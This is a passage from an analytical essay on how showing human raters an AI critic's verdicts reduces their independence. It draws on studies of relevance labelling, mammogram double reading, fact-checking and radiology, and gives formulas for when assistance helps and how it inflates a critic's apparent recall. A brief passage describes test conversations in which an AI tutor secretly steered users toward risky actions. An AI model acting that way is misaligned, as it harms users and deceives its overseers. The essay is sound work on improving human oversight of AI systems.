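The individual labels support the same conclusion. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors and often gave a passage the top grade, "perfectly relevant", when an assessor considered it "highly relevant". The published counts and averages imply that assessors who worked by hand graded about 43% of UMBRELA's top-graded passages one grade lower. Assessors who could see UMBRELA's grades graded about 30% one grade lower. They still used their own judgment, and moved 75 passages from "related", the lowest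 grade they were shown, to "perfectly relevant".

Upadhyay and colleagues found that system rankings from assisted labels resembled the fully manual ranking about as closely as rankings from UMBRELA alone did. One might expect a closer match if the help had made the labels better. The researchers conclude that automatic labels can replace manual ones for ranking whole systems, and that adding people to the process has no obvious benefit to justify its cost.

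But the test could easily have missed an improvement. A system that does well on one set of topics may do worse on another, so even perfect assisted labels would have produced a ranking somewhat different from the manual one. The researchers also point out that no two people judged the same topics independently, so we can't tell whether a correlation of 0.553 with UMBRELA is low or about as high as a second human assessor would have reached.

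The manual labels also contain mistakes. For a question about cancer rates on the east coast, one assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage. UMBRELA had marked that document irrelevant, so moving toward its label would have improved the assessor's.

The argument for full automation counts against the assisted conditions. The filter cut the number of passages to judge by about 40%, so assisted assessors still cost more than half as much as unassisted ones. Anyone who trusts UMBRELA can save that money by using it alone. But checking whether UMBRELA still works, for instance after developers have begun to tune their systems to it, requires assessors who haven't seen its labels.

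### Second readers in breast screening

Doctors faced the same choice long before language models. In many European screening programmes, two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader is "blinded" if the software hides the first reader's decision. The advice here comes from a person, but these programmes provide far more cases than the tagging experiment or TREC, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer.

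Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records of 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and in 33.0% if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made practically no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of these women at their first screening, whether blinded or not. Second readers seem to have been influenced by a decision to recall but not by a decision not to. If that carries over to AI critics, a false complaint would sway a rater more than a critic's failure to mention a real flaw.

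The shift is much smaller than in the experiment with suggested tags. Mammogram readers in England have extensive training and must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so they have more reason to trust their own judgment than an online worker with an unfamiliar list of tags. The records also don't show whether, or how, a second reader who could see the first reader's decision used it.

The shift is small, but it affects what happens to the women. When two readers in England disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides. When both want to recall a woman, most centres recall her without further review. The first readers wanted to recall about 39,400 women whose second reader was not blinded. If unblinding caused the whole 5.6-point difference, about 2,200 of these women missed an arbitration they would otherwise have had.

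The outcomes fit this account only for false alarms. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinded reading and 4.16% without it, and 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer with blinding, compared with 20.6% without. Blinding had no clear effect on how many cancers were found. Screening detected cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without. These were 82.4% and 82.6% of all cancers, including those that emerged in the next three years.

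However, the readers were not assigned to blinding at random. Most centres used the same procedure throughout, so blinded and unblinded centres may have differed in other ways. One sign of this is that first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09%, compared with 5.35%). That 0.26-point difference, which copying can't directly explain, is more than half the size of the 0.45-point difference among second readers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently if they know a colleague will see their decision, or that blinded centres may have had more experienced staff. They found a similar drop in recalls at six centres that used both procedures, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole drop.

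Blinding seems to have had a larger effect on cancer detection in the Netherlands. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blinded reading and 76% without. The programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so an independent second opinion could add a cancer that the first reader had missed, but it could also add a false alarm. False alarms affected 2.6% of women with blinding and 2.2% without. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because the rate of cancers found at screening did not differ. The advantage depended on fewer cancers appearing between screenings, 1.5 per thousand women with blinding compared with 2.1 without.

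The harm from losing independence therefore depends on what an organization does with disagreements. The Dutch programme acted on all of them, so copying could hide a cancer. In England, copying mostly removed a chance to cancel a false alarm. A developer who sends disputed items to a specialist is in the same situation as England, and an item never reaches the specialist if the rater copies the critic.

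Readers also seem to copy more from people they consider better than themselves. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations from a Scottish service in which second readers can't initially see the first reader's decision but may choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less.

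Skill alone would not produce that pattern, because two readers who judge independently should agree equally often whichever of them goes first, apart from chance and differences in the cases. But four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test in both positions agreed with the same partners significantly more or less often depending on who read first. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, though with only 11 readers they could have missed a link. They also had no record of when a reader had looked. If raters treat a strong AI model as the more experienced colleague, they may defer to it more as it improves, including on the items it still gets wrong.

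### Which mistakes raters let through

The amount of copying matters less if raters reliably catch the machine's mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether they do, using a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

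Raters caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were printed on every screen. Raters caught most of the errors that can be found by comparing two numbers, but missed most of those that require understanding the task. A developer who looked only at the reviewed labels would see few obvious slips and might conclude that the review had worked.

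Beck and colleagues had no unassisted group, so they can't show that deference to the AI caused the low figure. Raters working alone might have broken the same rules. The AI's suggestion for one table was correct, but recognizing this required knowing about two different ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of the raters rejected it. Raters who simply deferred would have accepted it, so a lack of understanding seems to have been at least part of the problem.

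Other results do point to some deference. Half of the sample had to enter the right value after rejecting a suggestion, which made disagreeing more work. These raters rejected fewer suggestions, right and wrong alike, and their accuracy barely changed. Raters who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Over half of the raters had not taken the survey, and they behaved like those who were favourable to AI, so an ordinary group of online workers may lean toward accepting suggestions. The researchers worry that AI developers, who probably like AI more than most people do, would miss errors when they review their own systems.

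Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. The second result is surprising, since one would expect people who begin with three bad suggestions to become more careful. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and colleagues (2025) found that raters correcting machine-made grammatical labels for an Alsatian dialect did adjust their effort to how good the labels seemed, and the finished labels reached a good standard. Perhaps these raters could tell good labels from bad ones more easily. Adjusting effort in this way protects against visibly poor suggestions, but not against the rule-breaking figures that most of Beck's raters took for correct ones.

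### Why agreement between assisted raters proves little

Researchers often judge labels by how much the raters agree. This makes sense when raters work separately, because people who make random mistakes seldom make the same ones. But if they have all read the same suggestion, they may agree because they copied it. Beck and colleagues note that several studies reporting high quality with machine-suggested labels measured quality by rater agreement.

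In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found that the same raters agreed with each other much more when they corrected labels suggested by a language model than when they worked alone. The raters labelled social media comments about the housing market, recording for example how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. The mix of labels also changed significantly between the two rounds. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so differences in the comments probably do not explain the change. Practice might account for some of the increase in agreement, because the assisted round always came second. The researchers regard the convergence as a loss, since they wanted to record how different people read the same comment.

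A small calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose five raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Now give them an AI that is also right 70% of the time. Each rater copies the AI's answer on a random 60% of the items and judges the rest alone. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but the raters agree more often and their errors are no longer independent.

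| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 70% | 70% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 73% |
| All five agree | 17% | 43% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1% | 14% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 84% | 73% |
| AI's apparent accuracy against the majority vote (true figure: 70%) | 63% | 95% |

Agreement rises while the majority vote becomes less accurate, because the five raters no longer judge the question independently. Using kappa doesn't solve this, because it corrects only for agreement by chance, not for agreement that comes from relying on the same source. If yes and no are equally common, kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.46.

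Agreement between raters can't distinguish a good assistant from a useless one, because it rises with either. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, each rater's accuracy would rise to 82%, and two raters would agree on 77% of items, up from 58% without assistance. With an AI that answers at random, accuracy would fall to 58%, but agreement would still rise to 69%. Real raters copy less blindly than this, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that convergence on the model's answer can be harmless. But they argue that researchers need grounds to believe the model is more correct than the people before citing agreement between assisted raters as a sign of reliability.

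Many projects also use agreement to decide which items a specialist reviews. They accept unanimous labels and send split votes to the specialist, reasonably assuming that a split vote means the item is hard or ambiguous. In the example, that rule would send the specialist 83% of the items without the AI and 57% with it. The lighter workload would look like a benefit of assistance, but the share of all items that the five raters unanimously get wrong, and that the specialist therefore never sees, would rise from about 0.2% to about 6%.

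## Calculating when assistance is worth the lost independence

Since assistance helps raters with the errors that a critic points out and can hurt them on the ones it misses, its overall value depends on how often each happens. Leaving false alarms aside for now, four numbers are enough to work it out:

- c, the share of real errors that the critic flags
- a1, the share of flagged errors that an assisted rater confirms
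- a0, the share of unflagged errors that an assisted rater finds anyway
- d, the share of all errors that an unassisted rater finds

An assisted rater finds c·a1 + (1−c)·a0 of the errors, so assistance finds more whenever this exceeds d.

Suppose the critic flags 60% of errors, assisted raters confirm 90% of those and find 20% of the rest, and unassisted raters find 40% of all errors. Out of 100 errors, an assisted rater confirms 54 of the 60 the critic flags and finds 8 of the 40 it misses, for a total of 62. An unassisted rater finds only 40. But if the critic's misses are no harder for people to find than other errors, the unassisted rater finds 16 of the 40 errors the critic misses, twice as many as the assisted rater.

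The break-even point is the value of c at which assisted and unassisted raters find equally many errors, which is (d − a0)/(a1 − a0). Here it is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so these raters would find fewer errors with a critic that flags less than 29% of them. The threshold rises to 50% if raters confirm only 60% of the flagged errors, and to 71% if unassisted raters find 70% of errors. If assisted raters search the unflagged material as well as they would alone, the threshold is zero and any critic helps.

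These numbers are invented, but real drops can be as large. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing an AI's suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The same formula gives average accuracy if c is the share of cases the AI gets right. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the averages were about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group. A radiologist who could beat their group's average alone would have been better off without the AI. If the AI had been wrong in only one of 20 cases, the averages would be 77% and 80%.

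Assisted raters may find fewer of the unflagged errors because they search less carefully. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report that people in an online fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating was uncertain. They estimate, however, that the reduced effort only slightly worsened people's own judgment. The errors the critic misses may also be harder to find, in which case the unassisted rater would find fewer than 40% of them too.

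### How good the critic appears to be

Recall is the share of real errors that a judge catches. The critic's true recall in the example is 60%, but a developer who doesn't know where the real errors are has to estimate recall from the errors that raters found. Assisted raters found 62 errors, and the critic had flagged 54 of them, so its recall appears to be 87%.

Unassisted raters found only 40 errors. If their misses are independent of the critic's, they found 40% of the errors it flagged (24) and 40% of the errors it missed (16). The critic therefore appears to catch 24 of the 40, or 60%. This matches its true rate because the errors in the unassisted labels are a fair sample, even though those labels miss most errors. The assisted labels contain more errors, but a disproportionate share are ones the critic flagged.

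The true odds that the critic flags an error are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The apparent odds are the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely a rater is to find a flagged error than an unflagged one. This factor is 1 for unassisted raters with independent errors. For the assisted raters it is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the apparent odds are 6.75 to 1, or a probability of 87%. If the assisted raters checked only the critic's list, the critic would appear to catch every error.

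Medical researchers have long known about this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes diagnostic review bias, which can arise when the people who decide whether a patient is ill already know the result of the test under study. It also describes incorporation bias, in which the test looks too accurate because its result is part of the reference label. Assisted labels can suffer from both. A developer who sends raters mainly the items that the critic flagged also introduces what *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls partial verification bias. Raters then find few of the errors in the unflagged items, so the critic's recall looks too high.

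Unassisted labels give the critic's true recall only if the rater and the critic don't find the same errors difficult. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard. The critic catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the unassisted rater catches 60% and 20%. Their overall rates are still 60% and 40%. But the rater now finds 50% of the errors that the critic flags and only 25% of those that it misses, so the critic's apparent recall is 75%. If raters are instead better at finding the errors that the critic misses, their labels understate its recall. For example, if a rater finds 30% of the flagged errors and 55% of the others, the critic's apparent recall is 45%.

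Small lesions around the roots of teeth often don't show on an ordinary dental X-ray, so people and software miss the same ones even if neither influences the other. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation in this area. In 34 of the studies, the reference label came from a person reading the same image as the AI, or its origin was unclear. One commercial platform had a recall of 92.3% against readers of the same images, but only 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that specialists had read without knowing its output. The two figures come from separate evaluations, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

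A rater who reads the same answer as the critic, with the same sources and under the same time pressure, may make some of the same errors even if she never sees the critic's output. Hiding the output removes only the dependence that seeing it would create.

### Judging apart

A rater and a critic can also judge every item separately and pool what they find. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the errors and flag 76%, compared with 62% for an assisted rater. In the example with easy and hard errors, they flag 70%. A third judge, the adjudicator, then has to decide the items on which they disagree.

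False alarms matter here because any false alarm, from the rater or the critic, can go to the adjudicator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have an error. The critic wrongly flags 20% of the sound items, and an unassisted rater wrongly rejects 5%. An assisted rater accepts 30% of the critic's false flags and rejects 2% of the other sound items. The adjudicator upholds 90% of real errors and 30% of false alarms, as an assisted rater does when checking a flag. When the rater and the critic both report an error, the item counts as flawed without adjudication. All mistakes are independent except where the assisted rater follows the critic.

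| | Unassisted rater | Assisted rater | Judging apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 100 | 40 | 62 | 71 |
| Found among the 40 the critic misses | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected, out of 900 | 45 | 68 | 71 |
| Human judgments needed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,259 |
| Critic's apparent recall against the final labels (true figure: 60%) | 39% | 83% | 82% |

Having the rater and the AI judge separately finds the most errors but requires 259 adjudications, or about 29 extra human judgments for each extra error found. If an adjudication takes as long as an ordinary judgment, each extra error takes about 15 minutes to find at the TREC assessors' pace of half a minute per document, and about 24 hours at the 50 minutes that CriticGPT's contractors spent on a program. Separate judging is therefore practical for short items, but for long ones it makes sense only if missing an error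 would have very serious consequences. The adjudicator must also uphold at least 73% of the disputed real errors for this method to match the assisted rater.

The last row of the table shows that the 60% recall from unassisted labels holds only if the rater's false reports are removed. The unassisted rater reports 85 errors, but 45 of them are not errors, and the critic flagged only 9 of those 45. Measured against all 85 reports, the critic's recall appears to be 33 out of 85, or 39%. A specialist who checked the reports and removed the false ones would restore the correct figure. When the rater and the critic judge separately, a developer should score the critic against the rater's first labels, with the false reports removed, rather than against the final labels. The final labels leave out the errors that both missed, and the adjudicator has seen what the critic flagged.

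With the critic's help, the rater finds 22 more errors than she would alone, but she also rejects 23 more sound items. The critic is worth using if missing an error is worse than rejecting a sound item. If only 20 of the 1,000 items had errors, she would find about 4 more errors and reject about 25 more sound items, so missing an error would have to be almost six times as bad as rejecting a sound item for the critic to be worth using.

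A developer can use the decisions of people who know the work to estimate how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists how likely a patient was to have a condition and whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. A sensible decision-maker acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The median radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which means recommending follow-up when the probability of disease is above one in three.

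The developer should also count the time that people spend on the AI's comments. AI advice can improve a verdict someone has already reached only by contradicting it, and Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point to evidence that experts spend a lot of time resolving such conflicts. They also note that having two radiologists read every image improves accuracy, but that the cost has kept most American hospitals from doing it. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, add the cost of asking a person to the cost of wrong answers and look for the arrangement with the lowest total. In their model, a person's answers depend on what the AI shows her, so a developer who changes the display has to measure a1 and a0 again.

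### How many raters a panel is worth

Averaging a panel's ratings reduces error less when the raters share errors. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n independent raters divides the error variance by n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n times that of one rater, so the panel is worth n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent raters.

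Five raters with a correlation ρ of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent raters. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more cannot raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2. The five raters in the earlier example, who each copied the AI on a random 60% of the items, have a correlation of 0.36 and are worth about two independent raters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference labels were the majority answers of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on about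 9% of the items. Shared difficulty seemed to explain only a small part of the shortfall, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss questions that are hard only for models.

Using different kinds of judges seems to help more than adding similar ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If human raters behave similarly, a second rater adds more by reading a different critic, or no critic, than by reading the same critic as the first rater.

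The formula is only a rough guide to votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula compares the variances of raw errors exactly only if all judges' errors have the same variance. The formula also describes averages, while the effect of a vote depends on the voting rule. Suppose five assisted raters judge each item in the worked example, each deciding independently given whether the critic flagged an error. Their majority vote finds 62% of the errors, the same as a single assisted rater. But it finds only 6% of the errors that the critic missed, and the critic's apparent recall rises to 96%, again leaving false alarms aside.

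The result changes if a report from any one of the five raters is enough to flag an error. Five unassisted raters then find 92% of the errors and five assisted raters find 87%, with similar numbers of false alarms. In this example, a single rater does better with the critic, but a panel of four or more does better without it. Real panels would gain less from extra members because some errors are hard for everybody. Still, a developer who pays for several raters per item has less to gain from a critic than one who pays for a single rater.

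### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who sees an AI's opinion has to decide how much it should change her own. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a patient has a disease, then notices a faint shadow on the X-ray that raises the odds to 2 to 1. An AI then reports the same odds. If the AI relied on something else, she should multiply the odds and arrive at 4 to 1, or 80%. But if it relied on the same shadow, its report adds no evidence and she should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. Treating the AI's view as separate evidence when it rests on the same information is a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

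The best-known evidence for this is the radiology experiment that Agarwal and colleagues first published in 2023. In the 2026 revision, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference label was the average opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved toward them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when the AI gave an intermediate one.

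More information can't make a perfect reasoner worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the radiologists' mistake. They modelled each radiologist's final log odds as a weighted sum of her own log odds and the AI's evidence. A perfect reasoner would give both a weight of 1, but would count only what the AI's prediction adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own log odds a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, and they treated the two as independent. So they gave the AI too little weight overall and failed to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own.

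Paying too little attention would only have made the AI less useful, but ignoring the overlap can do harm by moving someone in the wrong direction. For example, if a condition is rare, a 30% prediction from the AI would normally be a reason for concern, but it should probably reassure a radiologist who already considers the X-ray very suspicious. By the estimates, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move the wrong way in 22.5% of the assessments. Radiologists did get worse on these cases when they saw the AI's prediction. They improved on the 25.1% of cases where theory predicted a clear benefit and got slightly worse on the rest, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

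Two theoretical papers work out when this mistake outweighs the benefit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of assistance into the value of what the AI adds and a penalty for using it badly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives thresholds that depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If a person ignores the overlap and fully trusts the AI, assistance can do harm only if the overlap is above one half.

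Their thresholds can be converted into accuracy. Suppose a person is 76% accurate alone. If the overlap is 90%, an AI that is less than about 74% accurate makes her worse, and an AI that is more than about 77% accurate does better without her, so assistance is best only between those two levels. If the overlap is 50%, assistance never hurts, and the AI does better alone only above about 82%. More trust makes harm from a weak AI more likely, but it also lets the person benefit from a stronger one. Under this model, it seems better to build assistants that supply what people lack, even if they are no more accurate overall, such as a critic that runs the code or looks up a source the rater hasn't read.

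It is less clear how common correlation neglect is outside radiology. Kong and colleagues applied their model to people who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. The researchers could rule out complete neglect of the overlap, but they could not tell how well people allowed for it because it was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a weaker model. The overlap was largest in mathematics, at about 20%. Raters and critics who read the same answer may overlap considerably more.

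*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) casts doubt on the radiology model's psychological assumptions. The researchers asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise their estimates. Two other models predicted the 60,252 revisions better than a version of the radiology model did. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident opinion. When it confirmed what they already believed, they hardly changed them on average, although someone who counted agreement as new evidence should have become more confident. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute the underuse of AI mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment, not to distrust of the AI. They also predicted that, once the AI handled the cases it was sure of,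 showing people its view on the rest would raise accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.1%.

The break-even formula doesn't depend on which explanation is right, since a1 and a0 measure only what raters do. The explanation matters more for improving those numbers. Telling raters to trust the critic more would help if they undervalue it, but could hurt if they already count its evidence twice.

### A rule for each use of the labels

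Assisting raters makes sense for training if the critic's recall is above the break-even point and the extra errors found justify the extra false alarms. But the decision also depends on which errors remain. The assisted rater in the example misses 38 errors, 32 of which the critic also missed. Those 32 may have something in common that a language model could learn to exploit. If they would be especially harmful, it may be worth paying for the rater and the critic to judge separately.

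Assistance is suitable for comparing two systems only if the critic catches about the same share of each system's errors. Suppose both systems make errors in 30% of their answers, but the critic catches 70% of the first system's errors and 40% of the second's, perhaps because the critic and the second system come from the same model family. Unassisted raters would find errors in 12% of each system's answers. With the same a1 and a0 as before, assisted raters would find errors in about 21% of the first system's answers and 14% of the second's, so the second system would look clearly better although the two are equally good.

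Unassisted labels are the better choice for checking the critic or a related automatic judge, as long as someone confirms the errors raters report. These labels may miss most errors and still give the right recall. If the raters and the critic are likely to find the same errors hard to spot, the measured recall is best treated as an upper limit.

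## Choosing what raters see, and when

What raters see affects how often they confirm an AI critic's correct comments and how often they find what it missed. A developer can change what raters see more easily than it can improve the critic's recall. It can show them the AI's verdict or only its evidence, before or after they decide for themselves, on every item or only on some.

### Evidence without a verdict

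Jain and colleagues compared the widest range of options. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, copies out relevant quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a judgment. It does this 50 times per sentence. Its rating is the most common judgment, and its confidence is the share of valid attempts that gave that judgment. Because the output comes in separate parts, the researchers could choose which parts to show raters. They used ten groups of about 72 online workers each, including one group without help.

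The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right on 60.5% of them. The table shows three of the ten groups. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published averages.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | AI's apparent accuracy against these labels (true figure: 60.5%) |
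|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | about 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | about 62% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 74% |

Quotations helped raters where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped more where the AI was right, but raters did about 16 points worse where it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the gain. It would also make the labels useless as a check on the AI, because the AI would seem to be right on about 74% of the sentences.

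Even the quotations made raters somewhat less independent of the AI. Unassisted raters were wrong 1.3 times as often where the AI was wrong as where it was right, and with quotations the ratio was 1.7. The ratio rose mainly because correct help reduced raters' mistakes where the AI was right, as it did with the *DeepFact* experts. The AI's apparent accuracy is still close to its true accuracy because the mistakes raters share with the AI raise it, while their other mistakes lower it.

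Most of the other forms made little difference to overall accuracy. Search results without selected quotations left it at 68.7%. In the "debate" version, raters saw one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from having no help. The debate neither helped where the AI was right nor hurt where it was wrong, so raters may have ignored it. The debate version contained twice as much text as the next longest version, and the model had no training in arguing for both sides, so a better debate might do more.

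Jain and colleagues also tried two common remedies for over-reliance. They warned raters on screen in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, but raters still over-relied on it. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by being at least 80% accurate. The bonus seems to have made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Hiding the AI's judgments worked better than warning raters about them or paying them for accuracy. Raters took longer with every kind of AI help than without it.

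The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop where the AI was wrong has a p-value below 0.001. The overall gain from quotations has a p-value of 0.023, but the study tested nine forms of help, and even if none had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be up to one in five. Quotations also did not significantly outperform the version with reasoning and judgments.

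Quotations are not entirely neutral either. The researchers checked that each one matched its source word for word, but an AI chose them, and the ones displayed came from an attempt that agreed with the AI's final judgment. If that attempt missed a source that contradicts the sentence, the rater would not see it either unless she searched for herself.

### Sending only some items to people

Jain and colleagues' routing rule sends those 280 sentences to people. The rule accepts the AI's rating if the AI's confidence is above 62%, and otherwise uses a majority vote of human raters. Across all 1,918 sentences in the study, the AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Routing to unassisted raters raised accuracy to 89.3%, because their majority vote was right on about 71% of the 280 sentences. Routing to raters who saw search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

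These figures are probably too favorable. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. Also, the 91.3% comes from a separate round open to all previous participants, while the 89.3% comes from unassisted raters in the first round.

A later round suggests that much of the apparent two-point benefit of quotations may have come from practice. By then, unassisted raters from the same pool were 74.1% accurate on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. That is close to the 75.1% that individual raters achieved with quotations in the round that produced the 91.3% figure. Routing to practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference of about four sentences.

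Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered practised raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, as one might expect from the break-even formula. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again after a few months, with some raters still working unassisted for comparison.

The best form of help also depends on which items raters receive. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, raters would do better with reasoning and judgments than with quotations alone when the AI was right on more than about 74% of them. Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller forms of help beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But at high confidence the AI alone was more accurate than any group of raters, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not ask raters about those sentences.

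However, the rule is a problem for a developer who wants a check on the AI, because it never sends a person the sentences the AI is confident about. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on those sentences. Even in the 91.3% arrangement, these account for about three quarters of the remaining errors. The sentences that are sent to people can supply good unassisted labels, but those labels don't measure the AI's accuracy where it is confident.

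Xu and colleagues tested routing on more varied material and found much less benefit. They collected nine datasets covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception by AI assistants, and left one out of the routing test because the AI got almost everything in it right. They set their thresholds on 40% of the items and measured the results on the rest, which avoids the problem with Jain and colleagues' threshold. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items, and the best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items. The researchers estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

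One reason is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Sending exactly those items to people could have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence could not be used to identify them. Xu and colleagues' raters did worse than the AI even where it was unsure, unlike Jain and colleagues' raters, who did better than the AI on such items. On the deception datasets, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

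Routing items by kind may work better than routing them by confidence. Some of the deception items were conversations in which an AI tutor secretly tried to make the user do something risky. People tended to notice social manipulation, such as steering the user toward finding someone's email address, while the AI tended to notice technical threats, such as suspicious links. A developer could route these two kinds of item differently. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after examining the results, and it rests on few items, so it needs a new test.

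Xu and colleagues found that showing raters two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. The researchers call this difference over-reliance, and 61% of raters adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong. Still, the help does not seem to have made raters less accurate on those items. The second candidate was probably right some of the time, although raters tended to settle on the first and dismiss the second.

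### Judging before seeing the AI's view

If a developer hides the AI's verdict, raters lose its benefit on the items it gets right. A compromise is to let raters decide first and then show them the verdict. Researchers have studied this choice in settings including court cases and clinical imaging, where *Who Goes First?* (2022) involved veterinary radiologists.

The usual order in government is the reverse. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Nobody can tell whether the officials would have reached the same conclusions alone, because they never record a judgment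 before seeing the system's assessment.

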